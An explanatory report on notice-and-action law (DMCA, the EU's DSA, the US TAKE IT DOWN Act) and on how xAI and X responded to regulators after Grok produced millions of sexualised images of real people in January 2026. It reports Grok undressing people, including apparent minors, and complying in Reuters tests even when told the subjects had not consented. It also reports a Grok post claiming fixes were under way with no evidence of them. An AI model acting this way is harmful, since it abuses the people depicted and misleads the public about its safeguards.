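# How AI developers respond to formal notices of harm

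## What a harm notice is and how notice-and-action law works

A harm notice is a message that reports a specific harm or flaw to the developer of an AI system and requests action. A flaw here means any condition or behaviour of the system that breaks a safety, security or other policy, even if no one has been harmed yet. The sender may be a woman whose photograph a chatbot has turned into a nude image, a film studio that recognises its characters in generated video, a data protection authority, or a security researcher who has found a way to read other people's conversations. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train the model and usually run the product built on it, so they can change what the product does.

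When websites began to host other people's uploads, legislatures wrote procedures, called notice and action, for telling a site that something on it was unlawful. A service that receives a valid notice must assess it and act, or risk liability or a penalty. The US copyright procedure dates from 1998 and the European Union's general one from 2022. A US procedure for intimate images took effect in May 2026. Legislatures designed these procedures mostly for services that store what users post, and how far they apply to material that a model generates is disputed. They are still the best-developed rules for what a complaint must contain, how fast the recipient must act and who can appeal.

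### Four kinds of notice

A takedown request identifies a piece of content and asks the recipient to remove it or block access to it. The sender is usually the person the content shows or describes, or the owner of the rights in it. Content on a website has an address, and a moderator can delete it. But a chatbot's false sentence about someone may exist only in one user's conversation, then come back in different words when the next user asks. A takedown request to an AI developer therefore often asks the developer to stop the model from producing something.

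A vulnerability report describes a flaw that an attacker can use to breach the security of a system or its data. For example, an AI assistant could obey hidden text on a web page that tells it to forward its user's email to a stranger. The reporter normally reports the flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed period, a practice known as coordinated disclosure.

A regulator has legal power over the company it writes to. It may write to remind the company of a duty, demand documents by a certain date, or say it believes the company is breaking the law. It can follow the letter with an investigation, and often with an order or a fine, which no other sender can do alone.

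A researcher's disclosure reports a pattern of behaviour, so there is no item for the developer to delete. Academics, journalists or campaigners test a system and send the developer their results before or at publication. They might find, for example, that it gives crash diets in 40 of 100 conversations with accounts belonging to thirteen-year-olds. In most places, no statute obliges the company to answer.

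One fault can lead to several notices. For example, a person who appears in a generated image might ask for its removal, researchers might count how many such images the system will make, and a regulator who has read the count might write to the company. Each sender needs an escalation channel, which is a route for the notice to reach someone inside or outside the company with the authority to act on it. When a web form produces only an acknowledgement, a reply confirming receipt without any action, the sender usually cannot tell whether the form is connected to such a person.

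### What a notice changes in law

A company can plausibly claim ignorance of a harm until it receives a notice, and much of the law on online services depends on what the company knew. Under Article 6 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, a hosting service is not liable for what its users store as long as it does not know of the illegal content. According to Crowell & Moring's *Notice and Action Mechanisms in the DSA*, the host must also be unaware of circumstances that point to illegality, and once it has the knowledge it must remove the content or disable access to it. US copyright law protects hosts on similar terms. Neither system requires hosts to search for illegal content. Section 512(m) of the US statute rules out monitoring as a condition of protection, and Article 8 of the DSA forbids a general duty to monitor. Both systems therefore rely mainly on notices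 to make hosts aware of illegal content.

A vague message does not give a host knowledge of illegal content under EU or US law, though the tests differ. Under Article 16(3) of the DSA, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 16 DSA*, a notice gives the host knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. A report of a video that shows child abuse would meet that test. A restaurant owner's complaint that a review is defamatory often would not, because someone would first have to find out whether the review is true. The US copyright test is one of form. A rights holder's notice that lacks the required elements does not count as evidence of the host's knowledge, however obvious the infringement.

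Outside copyright, American law long gave notices much less force. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union*, a scholarly account of the European rules, contrasts them with section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act. Section 230 protects platforms from claims over users' posts even if the platforms know about the posts, with exceptions for federal criminal law and for certain intellectual property and sex trafficking claims. So a letter telling an American forum that one of its users has posted a libel creates no duty to take the post down.

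Notice-and-action statutes mostly do not cover vulnerability reports and researchers' disclosures. The company's knowledge still matters if the harm occurs and someone sues for negligence, because a dated message in its inbox is evidence that it could foresee the harm.

### Copyright: section 512 of the DMCA

Congress created the copyright procedure in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), as section 512 of the copyright statute. Section 512 gives online services a safe harbour, which protects them from money damages for their users' infringements if they meet stated conditions. To qualify, a host must name an agent to receive notices, publish the agent's contact details and register the agent with the U.S. Copyright Office. The registration lapses after three years unless the host renews it, according to the Office's guide, *Section 512 of Title 17*.

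The statute, in GovInfo's *Title 17*, has six requirements for a notice, and a sender has to meet them "substantially", not to the letter:

- the signature of the copyright owner or of someone with authority to act for the owner;
- the name of the work, or a representative list if one notice covers many works on one site;
- the material that the sender wants removed, with enough information for the host to find it;
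- contact details for the sender;
- a statement of good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law has authorised the use;
- a statement that the information is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the owner.

The penalty of perjury applies only to the sender's claim to be authorized to act for the rights holder. A sender who is honestly mistaken about infringement faces no penalty. If an incomplete notice identifies the work and the material and includes contact details, the host must promptly try to contact the sender or otherwise help them complete it. If the host does not, a court may treat the defective notice as evidence of what the host knew.

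After receiving a proper notice, the host must remove the material or disable access to it "expeditiously". Congress did not set a deadline in hours. According to the Copyright Office, the time allowed depends on the type and size of the service, and large services generally must act faster than small ones. The host does not have to decide who is right. It is not liable for removing material in good faith, even if the material later proves lawful, provided it promptly notifies the user who posted it.

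A user whose material has been removed can respond with a counter-notice. It must be signed, identify the material and where it appeared, and state under penalty of perjury that the user believes in good faith that the removal was a mistake or a misidentification. The user must also give a name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host forwards the counter-notice to the sender of the original notice and must restore the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the sender tells the host that it has gone to court. A lawful video can therefore stay offline for two weeks or more after its maker objects. The main deterrent to abuse is section 512(f), under which anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice owes damages to those injured by it.

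To keep its safe harbour under Section 512, a service must also have adopted, announced and reasonably implemented a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". Congress did not define "repeat infringers" or "appropriate circumstances". The Copyright Office interprets the law to mean that a user can become a repeat infringer through repeated takedowns alone, even if no court has found an infringement.

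Compliance is voluntary, as the Copyright Office stresses. A host that ignores every notice breaks no rule, but it loses the safe harbour. The copyright owner must then sue and prove the host liable under ordinary copyright law.

That prospect became less frightening in March 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a monitoring firm working for Sony and other music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices, each listing an internet address from which someone had shared music illegally. Cox issued a warning after the second notice for an account, then moved to suspensions, and could terminate the account after the thirteenth. Sony pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their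 bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified to it. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

The Court threw out the finding of liability. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. A plaintiff can prove intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service has little other use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the opinion appears to reject the older test, under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence",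 since providers that face no liability don't need its protection.

She may be proved right about access providers, but the position of hosts is less clear. Justice Thomas framed the rule for "the provider of a service" in general, which would include hosts, but they could still be liable for direct infringement, or vicariously if they profit from infringement they could control. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* predicts that most providers will go on following the DMCA procedure as an extra layer of protection. That seems likely, if only because they already have the forms, staff and software. But providers now act on copyright notices more out of habit and caution than they did in 2025.

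### The EU's Digital Services Act

The DSA covers all illegal content, from counterfeit shoes to threats, and imposes duties directly on services. A company that neglects these duties faces a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, even if no one could have sued it over the content.

Article 16 requires every hosting service to have an electronic reporting mechanism that is easy to find and use, and to accept notices from anyone. The mechanism must help the sender supply the reasons for thinking the content illegal, its exact location, a name and email address, and a statement of good faith. Someone who reports child sexual abuse material may leave out the name and address. The sender does not need to provide a signature, oath or proof of ownership. If the sender has left contact details, the host must confirm receipt without undue delay, and later report its decision and how to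 challenge it. Unlike the EU rule, Section 512 does not require the host to acknowledge the notice to its sender.

The host must then make a decision that is "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective" under Article 16(6), which again sets no number of days and does not expressly require removal. *How to Apply the Notice and Action Requirements under Art. 16(6)*, a legal paper on that provision, examines what action the host must take and how this duty relates to older takedown obligations. In practice, this differs considerably from the DMCA. An American host can check that a notice is in order and remove the material, while a European host has to judge whether the content is illegal.

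Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a host to give users a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their posts, stops their payments or suspends their accounts for illegal content or a breach of its terms. The statement must cover the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated tools and the available remedies. A notice saying only that the content was removed, which the DMCA allows, would not be enough.

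Appeals have two stages. Article 20 requires online platforms, meaning hosts that also spread users' content to the public, to run a free internal complaints system and accept complaints for at least six months after each decision. Both the user whose post was removed and the person whose notice was rejected can complain, and the platform may not decide complaints by software alone. Under Article 21, both can then take the dispute to an out-of-court body certified by a national authority. The body should normally decide within 90 days. The platform must engage with it in good faith and generally pays the fees. The body's decision is not binding, and either party can still go to court.

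Trusted flaggers are organisations whose notices platforms must handle with priority. An organisation earns this status from the Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority for the DSA, by showing expertise, independence from platforms and accuracy. *Granting of statuses and certification*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says Article 22 requires platforms to deal with these organisations' complaints without undue delay. An organisation can also lose the status. *Online Platforms*, from legalblog.ie, reproduces the rule that a platform which has received many imprecise or inaccurate notices from a trusted flagger must report this to the coordinator, who suspends the status during any investigation.

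Article 19 (see the European Union's article list) exempts micro and small enterprises from the act's section on online platforms, so they do not have to offer users an internal appeal or give trusted flaggers priority. They must still comply with Articles 16 and 17. Article 12, one of the due diligence duties in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, applies to intermediary services of any size and entitles users to a point of contact that is not fully automated.

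### The US TAKE IT DOWN Act

Copyright is a poor tool for people who want intimate pictures of themselves taken down. According to the Copyright Office's guide, the right to send a DMCA notice belongs to whoever took the photograph, so a person can use one against a stolen selfie but generally not against a picture that a former partner took. Copyright is even less useful against an AI-generated nude, because nobody photographed it.

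The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* became U.S. law on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including "digital forgeries", which are images made with AI or other software that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. Section 3 contains the notice procedure, which Congress gave platforms a year to build.

The person in the image, or someone with authority to act for them, sends a signed written request with enough information to locate the image, a brief statement of their good-faith belief that it was published without consent, and contact details. They do not need an account on the platform. The platform must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. In the same period, it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies, whereas the DMCA requires the rights holder to locate each copy. This duty covers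 only identical copies, so a second forgery made from the same photograph needs its own request.

Congress left most of the DMCA's safeguards against wrongful removal out of Section 3, which has no counter-notice, no restoration period and no damages for knowingly false requests. A platform that removes an image in good faith isn't liable even if the image was lawful, but one that fails to reasonably comply with a valid request risks a penalty. With two days to decide, a cautious platform will remove first. This serves victims, because two weeks of argument over a nude image would defeat the law's purpose. But people whose lawful pictures are removed by mistake or through malice have no statutory way to get them back.

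The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces section 3. It began on 19 May 2026 and opened a website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, for complaints about platforms that fail to act or have no request process (FTC, 2026). A week earlier, its chairman had sent reminders to fifteen companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and X. The same month, the FTC warned twelve "nudify" sites, which use AI to undress people in photographs. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) gives the possible penalty as $53,088 per violation. The two rounds show how much a regulator's letters can vary in force. The first was a general reminder of a deadline, while in the second, according to the FTC template, staff had reason to believe that the named site was a "covered platform" under the act.

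Most covered platforms are public services that primarily provide a forum for users' content. The definition also includes any service that publishes or makes available non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of business. The template for the nudify sites quotes this second part of the definition.

In its guidance for businesses, the FTC recommends steps that the statute doesn't require. It recommends that platforms give each request an identifying number and tell the sender whether they removed the image and, if not, why. It also suggests hashing, which turns an image file into a short digital fingerprint so that the platform can recognise the same picture if someone uploads it again. A platform can meet the statute's 48-hour deadline without replying to the sender. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) recommends that a person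 who hears nothing and still finds the image online after two days file a complaint through the agency's site, which lets them take the problem outside the company.

### What a developer can change after a notice

A host's basic remedy is to delete the content. An AI developer has more options, but most are less certain to work. They differ in how quickly an engineer can apply them and how much behaviour they cover.

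- An output filter is a separate program that checks the user's request or the model's answer and blocks some of them. In its simplest form it is a list of forbidden names or phrases, which an engineer can extend within the hour. Misspellings and other languages get past such a list, and everyone who shares a name on it disappears too. A classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise a category such as sexual images of real people, covers far more ground, at the price of errors in both directions.
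- Instructions to the model are text that the developer places, out of the user's sight, before each conversation. Changing them takes minutes. Models follow such instructions most of the time, but determined users can often talk them out of it. The instructions also belong to one product, so other companies that build on the same model may not have them.
- Many chatbots search the web or a document store before answering. The developer can exclude a page from these retrieved sources, rank it lower or require a better one. This helps when a false answer came from a bad page and does nothing about what the model absorbed in training.
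- Retraining changes the model itself. A developer can train it further on examples of the desired behaviour, or remove material from the training data and train a new version. The first may take days or weeks and the second months. Retraining can reach every product that uses the new version, but it can also disturb unrelated behaviour, and it is hard to show that a model has truly lost a piece of information. If the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, copies of the old version remain in other hands.
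- Account closure stops a person, at least until that person opens another account. It suits a notice about a dangerous user and leaves the system's abilities as they were.
- Withdrawal of a feature, for example switching off the editing of uploaded photographs, is the bluntest remedy and often the surest. Lawful users lose the feature as well, which gives the company a reason to bring it back. Some withdrawals are partial, covering one country or only the free version.

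The same kind of tool can provide a narrow fix or a general one. A narrow fix stops only the reported item, account, name or prompt, such as a filter that blocks one person's name. A general fix stops the whole class of behaviour that the notice describes, such as a filter that reliably catches sexual images of any real person. Developers have good reason to start with a narrow fix, because it is quick and the sender is waiting, but if they stop there, the same behaviour can continue in other cases.

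### Measuring a response

A company that sent an automatic email and a company that rebuilt a feature can both claim to have responded to a notice. Comparing their responses requires knowing how fast each company acted and how much it did.

Speed consists of three intervals, all counted from the day the developer received the notice or, if nobody recorded that day, from the day the sender sent or published it. The time to acknowledgement ends with the first reply. The time to the first measure ends when the developer changes anything about the content, the account or the system. The time to a confirmed remedy ends when someone outside the company has tested the system and found that the behaviour has stopped. This time is an upper limit, since a fix may have been working for weeks before anyone checked. If nobody outside the company has checked, the figure stays blank, even if the company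 has announced a fix.

Substance has five levels:

1. No action: the developer neither replies nor changes anything.
2. Acknowledgement: the developer replies and changes nothing.
3. Narrow fix: the reported item, account, name or prompt no longer causes the problem, but close variants do.
4. General fix: the class of behaviour in the notice has stopped, as far as anyone can tell.
5. General fix, explained and checked: the developer has also described what it changed, and outsiders have confirmed the effect.

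A developer that makes a change without ever replying is credited with the change but not with an acknowledgement. If a fix later fails, the response drops to the level it still meets. A reasoned refusal counts only as an acknowledgement, which can look harsh because some notices are mistaken and refusing them is right. But the scale records what a developer did, and whether the notice deserved more is a separate judgement. The score also depends on how the notice is worded. Someone who complains about one image describes a smaller class of harm than a researcher who has documented a thousand, so the same filter may fully answer the first notice but be a narrow fix for the second.

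Tern is an invented company whose chatbot has begun to give a retired teacher's home number as an airline's helpline. On 1 March she writes to Tern that the chatbot is making up helpline numbers and that hers is one of them. She gets an automatic reply on 2 March. On 9 March Tern adds her number to an output filter. The calls to her stop, but the chatbot starts giving passengers her neighbour's number, which differs by one digit. On 30 March Tern changes the system so that it gives a company's telephone number only after retrieving it from that company's website, and publishes a short account of the change. On 20 April a consumer group reports that it asked the chatbot for 300 helplines and received no private numbers. Tern's times are 1 day, 8 days and 50 days, and its response reaches the fifth level. If Tern had stopped on 9 March, the first two times would be the same, the third would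 be blank, and the neighbour would still be getting the airline's calls.

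## Grok's sexualised images: regulators write to X and xAI

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which in January 2026 also owned the social network X. X users could tag Grok's account under any post to get a public reply, press an "edit image" button on a picture, or use Grok's separate website or app. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X introduced a feature for altering photographs of real people, and users soon found that Grok would undress the people in them. Regulators in Europe and Asia wrote to the company within days of one another. Their letters, X's changes and several outside measurements are all dated, so readers can check the order of events.

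### The first days

Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated material, watched a stream of Grok's images on 31 December and saw about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute, which it called a conservative estimate. The same day, Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In a *New York Times* analysis, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) date the surge of interest to that post. Grok's account published more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, against 311,762 in the nine days before. At midday on Friday 2 January, users made 102 attempts in ten minutes to have Grok change what people in photographs were wearing, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026).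 Musk had posted laughing emojis about such pictures earlier that day.

The closest thing to an admission was a post from Grok's account, quoted by Reuters, that said "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". But Grok generates its replies to users, so the post is not evidence that anyone was working on a fix. xAI's own reply to Reuters was "Legacy Media Lies". An X spokesperson gave a fuller answer, but it put the responsibility on users and described a policy that applies to them rather than to Grok. TechSpot (2026) reported the spokesperson as saying that the company removes illegal content and suspends accounts, and that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content faces the same consequences as someone who uploads it.

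### Letters, a paywall, blocks and a wider restriction

On 2 January, French ministers reported the images to prosecutors and to the media regulator Arcom without waiting for the company. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) notes that some of the images of minors later disappeared from X.

According to Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, India's IT ministry wrote to X's chief compliance officer on 3 January, alleging that X had failed to meet Indian law's due diligence requirements and asking for a report on the action taken. The ministry demanded that X remove unlawful content, punish the users responsible, review Grok's technology and governance, and correct any shortcomings, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. X had replied by 8 January, when the *Times of India*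 reported that the government was not fully satisfied and would probably ask for step-by-step details of the measures X planned.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X and xAI on Monday 5 January and gave them until Friday 9 January to explain how Grok could produce undressed images of people and sexualised images of children, and whether X was failing in its legal duty to protect users. The same day, a spokesperson for the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, called the images illegal. On 8 January the Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. The order extended an earlier one and did not open a new investigation.

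X then made its first change to the feature, on 8 January according to Conger and colleagues, or between that Thursday and Friday according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Non-subscribers who tagged Grok with an image request now got a message saying that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images, with a link to subscribe. The "edit image" button on X and Grok's website and app stayed open to everyone. The paywall limited who could request images, and Conger and colleagues report that it significantly reduced their number, but Futurism (2026) pointed out that a subscriber could still have Grok undress a stranger.

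Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January, the first country to do so, and summoned X executives. Malaysia blocked it on Sunday and said it would keep the restriction until X and xAI had effective safeguards, particularly for images of women and children. On 13 January Malaysia announced legal action, saying that the companies had received notices and had not adequately dealt with the problem. Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can also ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

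On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. X said this applied to paying subscribers too (TechSpot, 2026). It also promised to geoblock such images by refusing requests from all users of Grok and X in places where the images are illegal (Channels TV, *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash*, 2026). X did not list those places, so nobody outside the company could test whether it had kept the promise.

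### What outsiders counted

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), an early systematic count for the foundation-funded research group AI Forensics, covers 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January at the request of about 8,500 users. The images were collected without filtering for content. A Google AI model classified each image by whether it showed a person, how old the person looked and what they were wearing. In 53% of the images someone was in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those images showed women. A manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions. The model classified 2% of the images as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud reviewed those by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young.

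Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. Of the replies that tagged it, 97.5% were to another person's post. This figure includes ordinary questions to the chatbot, so it doesn't measure consent. It is consistent with the worst cases Bouchaud describes, in which a teenager posted her own picture with a harmless request and men replied asking Grok to show her in a bikini, or for something much worse.

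The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok posted comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. CCDH used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample (65%) were sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, that gives an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that appeared to show children.

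CCDH's estimate of the number of sexualised images of children is based on 101 images in its sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes about age. CCDH also defined "sexualised" broadly, counting any image of a person in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. That would include Musk's own bikini picture. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the estimate as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, a legal category that in some countries is narrower than CCDH's definition. Australia's online safety regulator had examined some of the reports it received for possible child exploitation and found that they did not meet its legal threshold.

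Conger and colleagues worked from 525,000 images posted between 1 and 7 January. One AI model picked out the images containing women, another judged whether those were sexual, and reporters checked a selection. They conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million over nine days, were sexualised images of women. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, followed the Grok account for 24 hours and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. Oh estimated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised.

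The estimates range from 41% to 85% at least partly because the researchers counted different days, people and kinds of picture. Even Oh's count, the lowest daily figure of the three, works out at about 160,000 images a day. No procedure that requires each victim to report each image could have kept up with that. On 5 January one woman wrote under a sexualised picture of herself, "Immediately delete this". The US law that gives platforms 48 hours to comply with such a request did not bind them until May.

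### X's reply to Ofcom

In *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a letter of 27 January to someone who had asked to see X's response, Ofcom confirmed that X had responded by the deadline but refused to release the response. Section 393(1) of the Communications Act 2003 forbids Ofcom from disclosing information about a particular business that it obtained through its regulatory work, unless the business consents, which X had not done, or a statutory exception applies. Freedom of information law treats this prohibition as an absolute exemption, so Ofcom does not weigh the public interest in publication. A week later, Ofcom withheld the records of its own "urgent contact" with X on the same ground.

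The public therefore knows when X replied but not what it said. X may have sent a schedule of technical changes, or it may have repeated that users are to blame. Ofcom opened its investigation three days later. This is only weak evidence that the reply did not settle Ofcom's concerns, because Ofcom was investigating whether X had already broken the law, and even an excellent plan would not have resolved that question.

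Some secrecy is sensible, because a company will tell a regulator more about its safeguards if the people trying to get round them cannot read the reply. But the prohibition covers the whole reply, including anything that would not help someone evade a filter, and only X can waive it. In India, the public learned more about the quality of X's answer from one press report of officials' dissatisfaction than Ofcom is allowed to disclose about the reply it received.

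### What the restrictions stopped

AI Forensics sampled Grok's public images again on 13 and 14 January and found that the share showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% (*AI-Generated Image Abuse*, 2026). The sampling ended on the day X announced its second restriction, so at least part of the fall came before the announcement. The paywall would reduce the number of images, but there is no clear reason why it would change the proportion showing minimal attire, unless subscribers ask for different things. More probably, X had started to filter requests before saying so. The Commission had remarked, before the announcement, on "additional measures" that X was taking.

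Grok's behaviour on X itself did change, though not completely. Conger and colleagues found that its account now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

Much less had changed outside X. AI Forensics, working with *Wired*, reported that Grok's website and app would produce far more explicit images than its account on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding images and videos from Grok Imagine, xAI's generation tool, that showed people who looked like minors. It passed them to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French trusted flagger. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that takes reports of child sexual abuse material, had also found that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

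Reuters ran the most direct test, described in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*. Nine reporters in the US and the UK gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked it to put the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. In invented cover stories, they told Grok that the subject had not agreed. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporter had warned that the subject was especially vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said that the purpose was to degrade the person. One reporter told Grok that a colleague had suffered abuse as a child and would hate the picture. Grok made it, and made more after the reporter wrote that the man was crying.

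A second round on 27 and 28 January produced 29 images from 43 prompts, a rate of 67%, down from 82%. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed. Reuters could not say whether xAI had altered anything, and the companies did not answer its questions about this.

Reuters reporters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. That makes it hard to argue that a general fix was beyond the technology of January 2026. The reporters never asked for full nudity or sex acts, so the test cannot show whether Grok would have produced images that break American laws on intimate imagery.

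Officials mostly judged the restrictions by the announcement. Ofcom called it "a welcome development", and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks. The Commission said it would assess the changes carefully.

### Why British law reached X but not the Grok app

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers services where users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) said on 3 February that the act therefore does not cover a chatbot that interacts only with its own user, does not search across websites and cannot generate pornography. Ofcom also said that even when the act covers a chatbot, it generally does not regulate an image the chatbot generates without searching the internet, unless other users can share the image or it is pornographic.

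The law can treat the same picture differently depending on where Grok produces it. If Grok posts it under a woman's photograph on X, X must assess the risk of such images, take proportionate steps to keep users from seeing them, and remove them swiftly once it knows of them. Those duties do not apply if someone makes the picture in the Grok app and saves it to a phone. If the picture is pornographic, xAI must use effective age checks to keep children from seeing it, but that rule does not protect the woman in the picture. Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the standalone service's creation of illegal images, but it continued to question xAI and considered opening a case about age checks.

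Only Parliament can extend Ofcom's powers. In December 2025, before the affair, the responsible minister had told MPs that the government would look at how to regulate chatbots. As of Ofcom's last update, in October 2026, its case still concerned only X. Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent was already a criminal offence, and on 6 February 2026 creating or requesting one became an offence too. That change applies to people who use the app, but the gap Ofcom described is in the company's duties.

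### The investigations since

Ofcom has narrowed its investigation. While gathering evidence, it found that accounts that had not proved their age could, in certain circumstances, still see age-gated pornography on X. The flaw had no direct connection with Grok, and X fixed it at once when Ofcom raised it. On 14 October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator set aside its questions about X's duties to children, without making findings on them, to concentrate on illegal content. The case now covers the intimate images and child abuse material that prompted it. Nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice of contravention, which would let X respond before a final decision.

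The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, can investigate matters that Ofcom cannot. On 3 February, the ICO opened an investigation of X and xAI, covering how they developed and deployed Grok, whether they processed personal data lawfully, and whether they had safeguards against harmful manipulated images. It has not announced an outcome. Canada's privacy commissioner had extended an investigation of X to include xAI on 15 January.

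PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation on 14 January, the day of X's second restriction. Two days later, his office sent a cease-and-desist letter ordering the companies to stop generating non-consensual explicit images. Thirty-five state attorneys general also wrote to xAI to ask how it would prevent such images, including ones of people in bikinis or suggestive poses. When Reuters contacted Bonta's office after running its tests, the office said only that the investigation was "still very much underway".

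The European Commission opened its Digital Services Act (DSA) case on 26 January. The Commission will examine whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether X sent it a risk report beforehand, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). An official told reporters that X's measures had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*.

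Vergnolle, writing on 3 December 2026 with the case still undecided, thinks the failure began well before the first letter. The DSA requires X to report every year on the risks its service creates. X had filed three such reports without mentioning Grok as a risk, although in one it classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok belonged in the reports because it is either part of X's service or a related system. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect the same week, and Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new prohibitions more than it needs to enforce the old ones. That is fair for Grok on X, but the DSA case is about a platform, and a ban on the tools can also cover undressing apps that aren't part of one.

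### Letters, blocks or publicity

Publicity came first and, on its own, seems to have had very little effect on X. News organisations were reporting the images by 2 January, but X did not restrict the feature for almost a week. X may even have welcomed the attention. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

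The letters fit the timing of the paywall better. X introduced it the day before Ofcom's deadline or on the day itself, just as India's dissatisfaction and the Commission's retention order became public. The national blocks cannot have caused it, because Indonesia's came afterwards. But X might also have been reacting to embarrassment, since Bloomberg had published Oh's count on the Wednesday and Prime Minister Keir Starmer called the images disgusting on the Thursday.

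The restriction of 14 January has too many possible causes to single one out. Ofcom's formal investigation, two national blocks and Malaysia's threat of legal action all came in the four days before it. On 9 January three US senators had also asked Apple and Google to enforce their terms of service against the activity. According to a report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, X "changed tack under pressure from European regulators", but the report contains no evidence from inside the company. The blocks are also a plausible cause, because Malaysia had made safeguards the condition for restoring access, and X's promise to geoblock images where they are illegal looks like an offer to governments. California's investigation is the least likely cause, because the Commission already knew of additional measures before X's announcement.

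X probably acted when officials attached a deadline or a penalty to their complaints. Publicity mattered because it brought the officials in; Ofcom says its investigation followed widespread reports. The dates are not enough to distinguish the effect of an investigation from that of a block. X's internal messages might be, and the Commission has ordered X to keep them, along with other documents, until the end of 2026.

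### The record on the common measure

| Notice | First reply | First measure | Confirmed remedy | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's IT ministry, 3 January | within 5 days | 5 to 6 days | blank | 3, narrow fix |
| Ofcom, 5 January | within 4 days | 3 to 4 days | blank | 3, narrow fix |
| Ofcom on age gates, date unpublished | unknown | "immediate", according to Ofcom | blank | 4, general fix |

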